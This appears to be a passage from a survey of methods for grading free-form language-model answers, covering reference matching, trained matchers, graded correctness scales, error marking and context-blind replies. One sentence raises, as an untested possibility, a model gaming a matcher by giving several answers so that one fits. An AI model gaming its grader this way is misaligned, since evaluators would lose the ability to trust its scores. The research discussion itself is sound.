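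*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) also found that long answers were harder for a language model to grade. GPT-3.5 graded the short answers of a passage-reading system with 93.6% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 69.5% on Bing Chat's long answers, which a second human graded with 95.5% accuracy. Checking only whether the reference appeared in Bing Chat's answer was more accurate than GPT-3.5, at 82.3%.

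### Answer matching, step by step

Newer models are much better at this comparison, and Chandak and colleagues argue that they have made it the best available way to grade many free-form answers. They begin with a formal statement of the problem. Let $Q$ be a question, $R$ a model's response, and $A_Q$ the set of all correct answers to $Q$, which here is the acceptable set. Grading the response means deciding whether

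$$R \in A_Q$$

For most questions nobody can list $A_Q$, so evaluators replace this test with an easier one.

Multiple choice shows the model one member of $A_Q$ among several wrong answers. This makes grading trivial, but the model has to recognize an answer instead of producing one, and it can often do so from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the options without the questions. It chose correctly 83% of the time on a two-option version of TruthfulQA. On MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of academic knowledge, it was right 41% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

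We can also ask a judge whether $R$ is correct without giving it a reference. The judge then has to rely on its own knowledge, which can make judging the answer almost as hard as answering the question.

*Answer matching* gives the judge less to do:

1. The evaluator removes the options and gives the model only the question.
2. The model answers in its own words.
3. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the response and the reference $a$.
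4. The matcher decides only whether $R \equiv a$ given $Q$, that is, whether the response is equivalent to the reference in the context of the question.

The matcher may only have to recognize a paraphrase or convert a unit. It doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. For numbers, Chandak and colleagues' instructions allow a relative difference of up to 1%.

They first tested the method on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, because a rule-based program can reliably tell which answers are right. They measured agreement with that program by Scott's $\pi$, which corrects for agreement by chance:

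$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = m^2 + (1-m)^2$$

$P_o$ is the share of answers on which the two graders agree, and $m$ is the average of the shares that each marks correct. The correction prevents a grader from scoring well without judging the answers. If 70% of a model's answers are right, a grader that marks everything correct agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but $m$ is 0.85, $P_e$ is 0.745, and $\pi$ is −0.18.

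| Method | Scott's π on MATH |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option marked true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

The same DeepSeek model reached a $\pi$ of 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. About half of the answers were right, so 0.72 means roughly 14 wrong grades in 100, and 0.98 means about one. A model about 400 times smaller graded better with the reference than DeepSeek did without it.

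The true-or-false row shows why evaluators should check individual grades as well as totals. That method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but its low $\pi$ means that it often passed wrong answers and failed correct ones, and these errors nearly cancelled out.

### Agreement with human graders

No program can determine whether an answer in ordinary language is correct, so two of the researchers graded responses by hand. They graded 800 responses to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions, from GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without the options and whether it had only one correct answer. The researchers kept the questions that met both criteria, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, for the analysis.

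On these questions, the larger recent matchers agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even small Qwen3 models came close. Judges without the reference did worse. More than 80% of the strongest judges' errors were false positives, in which the judge accepted an answer that the humans had marked wrong.

However, the human graders also relied on matching. They compared each response with the reference because the questions were too specialized for them to assess unaided. The result is good evidence that automated matchers can do what human matchers do, but it doesn't measure how often a wrong reference misled both. When the reference is wrong, an answer counted as a judge's "false positive" might be correct.

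With most matchers, testing 17 models cost no more in total than it did with multiple choice, because models write shorter answers when they have no options to discuss.

### When matching is the wrong test

Matching a response to a single reference works only if the question is specific enough to have one correct answer, apart from paraphrases. In that case, a response matches the reference ($R \equiv a$) exactly when it is correct ($R \in A_Q$). If several different answers are correct, as with the restaurant question, a mismatch doesn't show that the response is wrong.

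Many existing questions don't meet this condition, even in subjects with definite answers, because their writers relied on the options to show what kind of answer they wanted. Removing them changes what a benchmark covers. In MMLU-Pro, the share of law, psychology and history questions fell, and the remaining set was skewed towards science and engineering. Chandak and colleagues recommend writing more specific questions, or listing several references where several answers are correct. They don't recommend matching for translation, summarization, proofs or code.

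Checking an answer directly is sometimes easier than matching it to a reference. If the task is "Write an odd number" and the reference is 7, a matcher has to reject 9, while a one-line program can verify that 9 is odd. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a request for a graph (a network of points and links) that contains a loop. A program can find a loop quickly, but deciding whether two graphs are the same under different labels is much harder. That comparison would also be pointless, since two correct graphs need not be the same.

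The study also did not test whether models can game a matcher, for instance by giving several answers to raise the chance that one fits. The instructions allow a response to include other answers if they are correct, but a matcher given only the reference may not be able to tell whether they are.

### Small trained matchers

Using a large model to decide whether "2.00" equals "2" takes a lot of computation, especially for a developer who has to grade millions of answers during training. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) revives BEM's approach with far more data. The researchers collected answers by 36 models to 15 benchmarks and had a large language model label each one correct or incorrect, given the question and the reference. Eleven people checked a sample, and their 3,212 judgments agreed with the labels 97.5% of the time. The researchers then trained a classifier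 with 210 million parameters on about a million labelled examples. The classifier takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor.

The baseline was the usual method of extracting the text after "Final answer:" and comparing it with the reference by fixed rules, such as exact match or ROUGE-L. The table gives each method's accuracy against the large model's labels.

| Type of task | Fixed rules | Trained classifier | Trained without the question |
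|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| Answers from a passage | 73.0% | 89.2% | 84.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 93.9% | 93.9% |

The last column bears on the definition of equivalence. Leaving out the question made no difference in mathematics, where two expressions are equal or unequal whatever the problem was. It lowered the result by five points on passages, where answers are phrases like "secondary school".

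The classifier did about as well as general-purpose judges with 12 and 14 billion parameters. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier because, unlike the other judges, it learned from labels by the same large model whose labels the test treated as correct. The high agreement with people limits how much this can matter. The results cover mainly English benchmarks with checkable answers, and even there the classifier misgraded about one in nine answers drawn from passages.

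### From yes or no to a scale

A yes-or-no grade has to put "Madison, which is also the state's largest city" in the same class as either "Madison" or "Chicago". Educational researchers met this problem long before chatbots, because a tutoring program has to know what is wrong with an answer before it can help the student. Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues (2013), in *SemEval-2013 Task 7*, organized a competition in which programs sorted students' short science answers into five classes:

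- correct, meaning a complete paraphrase of the reference
- partially correct but incomplete
- contradictory to the reference
- irrelevant, meaning about the subject but without the necessary information
- outside the subject, such as "I don't know"

They connected these labels to entailment. The reference should follow from a correct student answer combined with the question, because students leave out what the question has already said. One question describes a brown mineral and a black one and asks how to find out which is harder. The reference also explains what happens if the black one is harder, but a student who writes only that the harder one will scratch the other has still answered fully.

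The task was difficult for the programs of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best system averaged 0.55 over five test sets, compared with 0.44 for a simple method based on shared words.

Dzikovska and colleagues' scale has no class for an answer that is correct but different from the reference, because they removed questions with several unrelated correct answers. Chandak and colleagues did much the same twelve years later. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) adds such a class, and two more for answers that contain more than the reference, which current models often produce. The table illustrates the paper's eight classes with the question "Name three cities in Europe" and the reference "Paris, Rome and Vienna". The last column shows the average score, out of 100, that the paper's automatic metric gave each class across 1,638 human-labelled answers.

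| Class | Example | Average score for the class |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris, Rome and Vienna | 98.6 |
| Equivalent | Vienna, Rome and Paris | 86.8 |
| Alternative-correct | Oslo, Madrid and Prague | 31.7 |
| Overinclusive-valid | Paris, Rome and Vienna, which are all capitals | 49.9 |
| Partial | Paris and Rome | 78.0 |
| Overinclusive-invalid | Paris, Rome, Vienna and Cairo | 38.5 |
| Invalid | Cairo, Lima and Tokyo | 14.6 |
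| Contradictory | Europe has no cities | 4.2 |

The classes are ranked from best to worst, with the top three counted as equally good. The order is partly a matter of preference. Some people would rather have three right cities and a wrong one than only two right ones, and Yotkova and colleagues accept that evaluators may want to reorder neighbouring classes.

The metric, called CAP, should give scores that fall in the same order. It works in three steps. A small model first turns the question and each answer into a statement, such as "Madison is the capital of Wisconsin". A second model, trained for *natural language inference* (NLI), then estimates the probability that one statement entails the other, contradicts it, or does neither, which is called neutral. It does this in both directions. For each direction, the score is

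$$D = P_{\text{entailment}} + 0.30\,P_{\text{neutral}}$$

and the final score is

$$\text{CAP} = 0.85\,D(\text{reference}\to\text{candidate}) + 0.15\,D(\text{candidate}\to\text{reference})$$

CAP followed the intended order much better than older metrics. Its rank correlation with the scale was 0.60, compared with 0.27 for COMET (a trained machine-translation metric) and 0.11 for BLEU. Balamurali and Cheng (2025) likewise conclude in *Revisiting NLI* that inexpensive NLI-based grading is still competitive.

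But the table shows two large mistakes, and both follow from the formula even if the NLI model makes no errors. A partial answer earns 0.85 because the reference entails it and 0.045 because the relation in the other direction is neutral, for a total of about 0.90. A correct answer with valid extra detail has these relations reversed and gets 0.41. An alternative-correct answer is neutral in both directions and gets 0.30. On average, a correct answer that differs from the reference therefore scores below one that repeats the reference and adds something false.

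Alternative-correct answers were also common in practice. Yotkova and colleagues had people label three models' answers to 1,000 questions, with one person labelling each answer. Of GPT-4o's 999 labelled answers, 379 were exact or equivalent, 213 added valid detail, and 235 were correct but different. A matcher that followed Bulian and colleagues' rule perfectly could accept at most 59% of the 999 answers, although 83% were fully correct. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 57% and 81%. The gap is probably this wide because the questions came from multiple-choice tests, and many no longer had just one answer without their options.

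## Nonsensical and ungrammatical answers

An evaluator can spot some faults in an answer without a reference. Nonsense and bad grammar are the clearest examples, so the evaluator can check for both before comparing the answer with the reference.

An answer is *nonsensical* if it conveys no coherent meaning, whatever the prompt was. It is *ungrammatical* if it breaks the rules of the language variety in use, even if readers can recover the meaning. For example, the restaurant answer "Take the station to the Indian place near her" is grammatical but nonsensical, while "Take she to Indian place near station" is clear despite three grammatical mistakes.

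The same contrast occurs in real text. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) quotes a sentence about anxious cats "breaking apart different parts of the brain" to stop others from escaping. The sentence is well formed, but what it describes is hard even to picture. *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification* (Choshen and Abend, 2018) quotes a learner who wrote "This is especially to people who are overseas." The sentence is missing a word such as "true" or "relevant", but its meaning is clear.

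A nonsensical answer has no content to grade, so the grader can stop there. An ungrammatical answer may still have the right content, so it makes sense to note the error and grade the content anyway. How much the error counts depends on what the answer is for. Grammar matters in text meant for publication, for example, but hardly at all in a restaurant recommendation.

Some evaluation schemes merge the two faults. In *SNAC*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) had readers mark problems in machine-written summaries of books and films, with one label for "ungrammatical or nonsensical" text. When crowd workers judged sentence by sentence, they agreed much less about language faults (Krippendorff's α = 0.22) than about breaks in the story (α = 0.59), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The merged label is probably not the only reason for the lower agreement, because the language faults also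 included repetition and unclear pronouns.

A grader can check grammar without a reference, but sometimes needs to see more than one sentence. For example, "She works in Osaka" is grammatical on its own, but its tense is wrong in a paragraph about a job she left last year. Wang and Yuan (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of Grammar Error Correction*, compared teachers with a correction program on 300 sentences by Japanese students. The teachers found 437 grammar errors visible within the sentence, and the program caught 241 of them. The teachers also found 126 errors that depended on the surrounding text. The program caught one of these, having received only the sentences.

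### The Scarecrow scheme

By 2021, crowd workers could no longer reliably tell GPT-3's writing from a person's. Dou and colleagues responded with Scarecrow, a scheme in which readers mark specific problems instead of giving an overall impression. They prompted four models, the largest of which was GPT-3, with the first sentence of a news article and collected paragraph-long continuations.

Ten trained crowd workers read each paragraph. For every problem, a worker

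1. marked the shortest stretch of text that contained it, called a *span*,
2. chose one of ten categories,
3. rated its severity from 1 (hardly matters) to 3 (almost ruins the text), and
4. wrote an explanation.

The workers marked about 41,000 spans in 1,300 paragraphs. The ten categories fall into three groups:

- **Language errors:** grammar and usage, redundancy, self-contradiction, incoherence, and text that is off-prompt, such as a remark about dentists in an article about dogs.
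- **Factual errors:** bad arithmetic, false facts (Justin Trudeau as prime minister of Japan) and breaches of common sense, such as a dress made at a spa.
- **Reader issues:** technical jargon, and claims that a reader would have to look up.

Dou and colleagues' category "Incoherent" comes closest to nonsensical, although they define it as confusing text that fits none of their other categories. Incoherence became rarer with each increase in model size. Grammar errors stopped falling before GPT-3, but they were already a minor problem. A worker reading one GPT-3 paragraph marked a grammar error about one time in four and incoherence about one time in five.

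The same worker marked, on average, about one claim per paragraph as needing to be looked up. Dou and colleagues don't count these reader issues as errors, because they depend on what the reader knows. An "800-megawatt photovoltaic plant" may be jargon to one person and plain English to another, and the figure may well be correct. Articles by journalists received more of these marks than any model's text, probably because news reports are full of names, dates and figures. An evaluator who counted reader issues as errors would penalize answers for being specific.

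### What happened when people marked human text

Dou and colleagues also included 79 paragraphs from the original news articles, without telling the workers which paragraphs a person had written. The workers marked errors in those too. At its best settings, GPT-3's text received about as many error marks as the journalists' text, which would suggest that GPT-3 made no more errors than the journalists did.

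One of the researchers then checked a sample of 160 marks, ten for each type of error from each of the two sources. Dou and colleagues estimated that 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text were legitimate, compared with 9% of those on the human text. Since the two sources had similar total numbers of marks, GPT-3's paragraphs contained roughly five times as many real errors as the human ones.

The journalists' paragraphs must also have drawn more false alarms than GPT-3's, perhaps because people paid to find errors keep looking until they find some. The check was small and relied on one person's judgment, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between them is large.

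The human paragraphs were needed to show how many error marks people put on good writing. This matters more as models improve, because a larger share of the marks on their answers will be false alarms. A count of error marks on a model's answers therefore means little unless the same people have also marked human answers without knowing which answers were human.

### Where grammar becomes preference

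Some of those false alarms probably reflect disagreement about what counts as correct. Everyone who knows standard English rejects "take she", but people disagree about many other phrases.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) includes nine tasks. In one, models had to decide whether each of 1,284 uses of "in", "on" and "at" was right, and correct it if it wasn't. The examples came from interviews with advanced learners of English whose first language was Spanish. The models agreed with a human annotator in 87.3% to 93.6% of cases.

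The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, disagreed with the annotator about 82 times. Tichý and colleagues read through these cases and found few clear mistakes by either. Mostly, the model accepted phrases that the annotator did not, such as "buy something in McDonald's". Some of the annotator's corrections reflected only regional usage or style, such as changing "a tour in the centre of Europe" to "a tour around the centre of Europe". The model also accepted some doubtful phrases, such as "go in a pub". The annotator had no detailed rules for what to include.

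The 93.6% measures how closely the model matched one person's standard. The model's rate of real mistakes was probably lower than the remaining 6.4%, but we can't say how much lower because Tichý and colleagues did not count the types of disagreement.

Experts also overcorrect. In Wang and Yuan's 300 sentences, the program did not make 531 of the teachers' corrections. On review, 23 of these changed something that was already right, and another 29 were debatable because usage is shifting. Although told to correct only grammar, the teachers changed meaning or word choice in 113 of the 531.

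### Minimal corrections and fluency rewrites

People who agree that a sentence is wrong may still disagree about how much of it to change. A *minimal correction* fixes only what breaks a rule, while a *fluency rewrite* keeps changing the sentence until it sounds natural to a native speaker. For example, a minimal correction of "Take she to Indian place near station" is "Take her to the Indian place near the station." A fluency rewrite might be "There's an Indian place near the station you could take her to."

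A minimal correction and one that also improves fluency can both be good, but an overlap metric that uses one as the reference will penalize the other. According to Grammarly's *Paving the Way for Human Level Sentence Corrections*, about 60% of the human corrections in JFLEG, a set of learners' sentences with four corrections each, were purely minimal, and about 30% included fluency edits.

Minimal corrections also vary a good deal. Bryant and Ng (2015), in *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, had ten native speakers correct the same 50 student essays. One sentence began "To put it in the nutshell", and the ten correctors produced ten different versions. Most changed "the" to "a", two also cut "To put it", one wrote "In summary", and one left the phrase alone. Across all 50 essays, the most active corrector made 5,560 changes and the least active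 made 2,391.

Researchers usually score corrections by the individual changes, or *edits*. Precision $P$ and recall $R$ work as they do in F1, but count shared edits instead of shared words. The usual summary gives precision more weight, because a false correction does more harm than a missed one:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P+R}$$

Bryant and Ng scored each person against the others, and did the same for the best system from a 2014 competition. When there were several references, the scoring program used the one that best fitted each sentence.

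| References | A human corrector | Best 2014 system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.9 | 28.2 |
| 2 | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| 5 | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| 9 | 72.6 | 53.5 |

A competent person scores 46 out of 100 against another. Bryant and Ng suggest dividing a system's score by the human score. With nine references, the 2014 system reaches 74% of human performance by this measure.

How much people agreed with each other also depended on the type of error. For noun number ("two dog") and subject–verb agreement ("she go"), people scored almost 90 against nine others. They scored much lower on word choice, word order and linking words, where there are many ways to correct a sentence and it is often unclear whether it needs correcting. Noun number and subject–verb agreement are therefore the most reliable categories for an evaluator who wants to count errors and not preferences, and word choice is the least reliable.

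### More than a thousand valid corrections

Choshen and Abend tried to estimate how many valid corrections a sentence has. They collected many corrections of 52 short sentences from crowd workers told to change only what was necessary. They used a statistical method, originally built to estimate how many variants of a gene remain undiscovered, to infer how many corrections nobody had yet written.

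A sentence of at most 15 words had about 1,351 different corrections on average. One or two common corrections accounted for 37% of what people write, and the rest were rare. Three other people checked the corrections and judged even the rarest valid 78% of the time, so the number of valid corrections is probably somewhat lower than 1,351 but still far too many to list.

The ceiling that a single reference puts on scores is very hard to remove because many valid corrections are rare. Choshen and Abend imagined a perfect corrector that makes only valid corrections, each as often as people do. Even with 20 references, its output would exactly match one of them only about half the time. With two references, then the usual number, its $F_{0.5}$ would be 0.42.

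Two real systems scored higher than 0.42, even though they were far from perfect, by making few, safe changes. However, 0.42 is a low estimate of human performance, since Bryant and Ng's correctors averaged 0.57 against two references on full essays. The claim that these systems had overtaken people therefore depends on which human score one uses.

The incentive to make few changes does not depend on that figure. Suppose that a system suspects an error in a phrase. Let $p_d$ be the probability that the phrase really is wrong, $p_c$ the probability that the system can produce a valid correction, and $p_r$ the probability that a valid correction is among the references. If the system leaves the phrase alone, it gets credit with probability $1-p_d$. If it corrects the phrase, it gets credit with probability $p_c\,p_r$. So it does better to leave the phrase alone whenever

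$$p_c\,p_r < 1-p_d$$

For example, suppose a system is 80% sure there is an error and has a 70% chance of correcting it properly. If the references cover a quarter of valid corrections, correcting earns credit 17.5% of the time and doing nothing earns it 20%. If the references covered every valid correction, correcting would earn credit 70% of the time.

The systems of that period behaved as this argument predicts. Human correctors changed six words in 36 of the test sentences, while no system did so in more than five sentences. Systems were also least likely to correct the kinds of error that have many valid corrections. Choshen and Abend acknowledge that the scoring may not have caused this, since those errors are also harder to correct.

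They reject Bryant and Ng's idea of dividing each system's score by the human score, because a constant factor can't fix a bias that affects systems making many corrections more than those making few. References written for fluency wouldn't help either, since there are even more ways to make a sentence natural than to make it grammatical.

A simpler way to grade a model's answers is to check whether each one contains an error, without comparing it with anyone's correction. Wang and Yuan tried both approaches on a grammar-correction program. When the program had to match the teachers' corrections exactly, its precision was 64%. When people checked only whether it had found a real grammar error, its precision was 98%. Part of the difference comes from valid alternatives. The program and the teachers both found 241 errors that were visible within the sentence, and for 39 of these they chose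 different but acceptable corrections. The rest has other causes, since the second test used fewer sentences and left out errors of meaning, spelling and punctuation.

### How common these faults are now

Small models still produce nonsense, especially in languages other than English. Alsubhi, Alhusayni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Small Language Models for Arabic Language Processing*, gave 240 Arabic tasks to twelve models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. One model began a short story, got stuck on a phrase about cutting a piece of wheat, and ended in a mixture of Chinese and English. Another, asked for an area, kept repeating the same wrong explanation.

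Every prompt asked for Arabic only. Three language-model judges scored the answers, and people then reviewed the 561 on which the judges disagreed most. Of these, 63 contained reasoning in Chinese or Japanese, and all 63 came from three models:

| Model | Reviewed answers with Chinese or Japanese | As a share of its 240 answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, distilled into Llama | 31 | 13% |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled into Qwen | 25 | 10% |
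| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 3% |

The shares are minimum figures because nobody reviewed the other answers. A fluent Chinese answer is context-blind rather than nonsensical, since it ignores the instruction to write in Arabic, but a sentence that switches languages halfway may be meaningless. A program can detect both by checking which script the answer uses. A separate check is useful because the judges sometimes gave good marks to correct answers that were not entirely in Arabic.

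Size explains only part of the difference between models. The largest model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, got the best overall score (4.5 out of 5). But Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters scored 3.3, ahead of both distilled DeepSeek models and Yi, which has 9 billion. Alsubhi and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how well the models were trained for Arabic and for following instructions. These scores measure overall quality, so they are only indirect evidence of nonsensical answers.

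Larger models can also break down under unusual settings. Tichý and colleagues varied the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each word is. At a temperature of 1.5, DeepSeek-V4 Pro produced no usable answers in either of two runs, and GLM-5.1 failed on 28 of 345 items, largely because the models could no longer keep to the required format. Both worked normally at their default temperatures. When a strong model seems to write gibberish, the settings are therefore worth checking before concluding that the model itself is at fault.

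### Language models as error markers

Having ten people read every answer is expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the marking. Dou and colleagues trained a small model on their own data and compared it with a single worker, using the other workers' marks as the standard. The single worker found only 15% of the incoherent text that the others had marked, while the model found 34%. The worker's precision was somewhat higher, at 69% against the model's 59%.

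General-purpose models can do this work without special training. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had six models from 2024 and early 2025 mark spans in short reports written from data (such as weather forecasts), translations, and propaganda. The models received the same guidelines as human annotators and had to give a category and a reason for each mark.

Seven of the researchers then judged 216 of the models' marks on the reports and the propaganda, without knowing which model had made them. They found 49.5% fully correct overall, and 56.4% for the models that reason at length before answering. They also judged 108 marks made on the reports by trained crowd workers who had passed a qualification test, and found 45.3% fully correct. The models did about as well as the workers, but slightly under half of each group's marks were fully correct.

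Many of the models' faulty marks identified a real problem but put it in the wrong category. Others were too strict, such as a complaint that a report had rounded a number. Occasionally a model marked a passage and then explained that the passage was correct. Detailed guidelines helped. Without them, Llama 3.3's score for overlap with the researchers' own marks fell from 0.20 to 0.11.

The models were much cheaper. Marking 1,000 reports cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini.

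These results mostly concern errors of meaning. The reports' categories included incoherence and repetition but not grammar, so the results provide little evidence of how well models mark grammatical errors. The models are also about two years old, and newer ones may well do better.

Even the models' correct marks only partly overlapped with the human ones, by 51% when the category was ignored and 24% when it had to match. People had therefore probably missed some real errors, and a model that found them would have lost points.

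## Answers that ignore the context

A *context-blind* answer is well formed and meaningful, but wrong for its prompt because it ignores something the prompt says or implies. For example, "Take her to the steak place near the station" is clear and would be good advice for many visitors, but it is wrong when the prompt is about a vegetarian sister. A grader can spot broken grammar or nonsense without reading the prompt, but has to read it to spot this kind of error.

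The table shows the main forms of answers that ignore the context, using the same prompt as before: "My sister is vegetarian and lands at six. Where should I take her to eat?"

| Form | Example | What the answer ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Off topic | The airport has two terminals. | the question |
| Contradicts a stated fact | As she lands at noon, try Luigi's for lunch. | "lands at six" |
| Ignores an instruction | A list of five restaurants, when the user has also written "just one, please" | the request for one |
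| Misses an implication | The vegetarian café that closes at five | she can't eat there before she lands |
| Meets only some conditions | The steak place, which is open until midnight | "vegetarian" |

A scorer can test for context-blindness by checking whether the answer would be acceptable if one detail of the prompt were different. The steak place would be fine if the sister ate meat, so the answer is context-blind. Only one detail should change, because almost any short answer is right for some question. "Chicago" is a correct answer to "What is the largest city in Illinois?", but that doesn't make it a context-blind answer to "What is the capital of Wisconsin?" Changing one detail also shows which part of the prompt the answer ignored.

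### Replies that only look relevant

BLEU, BERTScore and similar metrics can't apply this test because they don't take the prompt as input. Evaluators can check whether other graders apply it by giving them bad answers that look relevant.

Sai and colleagues collected such answers for DailyDialog++, their dataset of conversations that each have several human replies. For each of 11,429 conversations, annotators also wrote five *adversarial irrelevant replies*, which use words from the conversation or related words but don't answer it. In one conversation, a speaker says that doing 30 push-ups a minute is "a piece of cake", and the other speaker doubts it. A good reply is "Start your timer, here we go", and an adversarial one is "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?"

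Sai and colleagues trained a model that uses the conversation to judge replies. It scored 88% at telling good replies from random ones, but only 67% against adversarial replies, more than half of which it accepted. It had apparently learned to check whether a reply was on the same subject, which is not enough to tell whether the reply makes sense.

Training the model on both random and adversarial replies raised its score on the adversarial ones to 93%. Some of that gain may come from the model recognizing the annotators' habits. Their adversarial replies averaged 13.8 words, compared with 10.1 for the good ones, so length alone helps tell them apart. Another model, trained only on adversarial replies, scored 88% on those but 60% on random replies, which should have been easier.

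General-purpose judges make the opposite mistake. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DRE*, tested several on DailyDialog++:

| Grader | Good replies accepted | Adversarial replies rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 97% |
| Gemini | 81% | 95% |
| Claude 3 | 81% | 96% |
| Small model trained on this dataset | 92% | 90% |

If half the replies were good and half were bad, nearly nine in ten of GPT-4's mistakes would be rejections of good replies. GPT-4 rarely accepted an irrelevant reply, but it was too strict about what counts as relevant. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are probably out of date.

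Evaluators can also test a judge by damaging a good reply, for instance by changing a name or adding a contradiction. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023) tested judges of that time this way and found that none was robust to every kind of change.

The judge's instructions can also group answers that ignore the context with answers that contradict it. In a sample prompt from *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge rates an answer's use of context from 1 to 5, and the lowest score means "Ignores context or contradicts it". An evaluator who wants to tell these apart has to ask about each separately.

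### Changing the context to test the judge

An evaluator can also keep the answer fixed, change the context, and see whether the judge's verdict changes. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* with 13 judges that labeled user requests as safe or unsafe. In one set of 194 requests, the label depended on slang or events that the judges were unlikely to recognize. Each judge received the requests without an explanation, with the right explanation, and with one that belonged to another request.

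The right explanation raised the judges' average F1 score on the labels by 0.06, or about 10%. The wrong explanation did not noticeably lower it. The judges could therefore use new information and disregard information that didn't apply.

The judges did much worse when the context conflicted with what they had learned in training. When the instructions redefined "unsafe", they mostly kept to their own definition. Labeling safety differs from grading answers, but *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports a similar problem in question answering. It replaced the reference with a different answer and told judges to grade against the replacement. All the judges became much less accurate, often rejecting candidate answers that matched the new reference.

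A judge's tendency to rely on its own knowledge over the reference can be useful if the reference is wrong. But if the prompt describes a novel in which Milwaukee is the capital of Wisconsin, a judge that marks "Milwaukee" wrong is itself ignoring the context.

### Answers that fit two clues out of three

Judges are unnecessary when the prompt allows only one answer. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) describes such a test, built from Dutch word puzzles. Each puzzle gives three clues to different meanings of the same word. For example, the clues "a football coach", "an alcoholic drink" and "a profession" lead to *advocaat*, a coach's surname, a drink similar to eggnog, and the Dutch word for a lawyer.

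Other words fit only two of these clues. "Rose" names a coach and a drink, *boer* (farmer) a coach and a profession, and *kardinaal* (cardinal) a drink and a profession. Each would be right if the prompt left out one clue, so each is context-blind by the test above.

van Noord and Voors sorted the answers that didn't match the key on 200 puzzles. The table shows a small Dutch model, two versions of GPT-5.6 at their highest reasoning setting, and the better of the two people who attempted every puzzle.

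| Answer | Fietje 2 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 1 | 17 | 7 | 47 |
| Repeats part of a clue | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Completely wrong | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fits one clue | 90 | 7 | 3 | 15 |
| Fits two clues | 35 | 16 | 13 | 16 |
| Related word form that doesn't fit all three | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Fits all three, but not in the key | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 188 | 47 | 28 | 79 |

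The last two rows before the total cover, in order, answers that look like the key but fail a clue and correct answers that differ from the key. In one puzzle, the clues are a caregiver, a member of a religious order and a family member. The key was *zuster* (sister), but *broeder* (brother) fits just as well.

To see how many other correct answers they had missed, van Noord and Voors reviewed 532 more unique answers, each given at least six times across their experiments. Only three (0.6%) should have been accepted, so exact match is nearly always right for this test. All three were other forms of the word in the key, such as the plural *noten* for *noot* (a musical note, a remark in a text, or a nut).

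In some other tests, most mismatches are acceptable. In Yotkova and colleagues' data, 407 of GPT-4o's answers neither matched the reference nor contained it with valid extra detail. Of these, 235 (58%) were correct. The two tests differ mainly in their prompts. Van Noord and Voors started with 97,707 Wikipedia pages and kept 222 puzzles, after discarding any with an obvious second answer. Many of Yotkova and colleagues' questions allowed several answers.

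Even in the puzzles, correct alternatives made up 11% of Sol's mismatches, compared with 6% of Luna's and none of Fietje's. The counts are small, but the pattern makes sense because as a model makes fewer errors, correct alternatives become a larger share of its remaining mismatches. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the 0.6% will hold for a stronger model.

Removing clues from the prompt makes more answers acceptable. Sol matched the key 88% of the time with three clues, 63% with two and 10% with one. The one-clue answers that missed the key weren't necessarily bad. If the only clue is "a football coach", "Rose" is a perfectly good answer, but the key is still *advocaat*.

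### Writing for a particular time and place

A prompt can also narrow the set of acceptable answers without reducing it to one. In Underwood, Qiu and colleagues' *Chronologic* (2026), models must answer as someone in an English-speaking setting between 1831 and 1930 might have. The references come from 187 texts of the period. Each of the 866 questions has a frame that describes the setting, such as an American encyclopedia from 1897.

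The frame can reverse the right answer. One question is how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The frame specifies an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, who points out that Indians had founded the Hindu College before Macaulay's famous memorandum. A British government report from 1882 credits Macaulay, so its answer is authentic but wrong for this frame.

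An answer can also be wrong when everything it states is true, if it doesn't fit the context of the question. Another question asks what a 1924 radio textbook would give as the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna. These antennas did not exist until the 1940s, so the correct reply is "insufficient information", and an answer that lists their real advantages is wrong because it doesn't account for the date.

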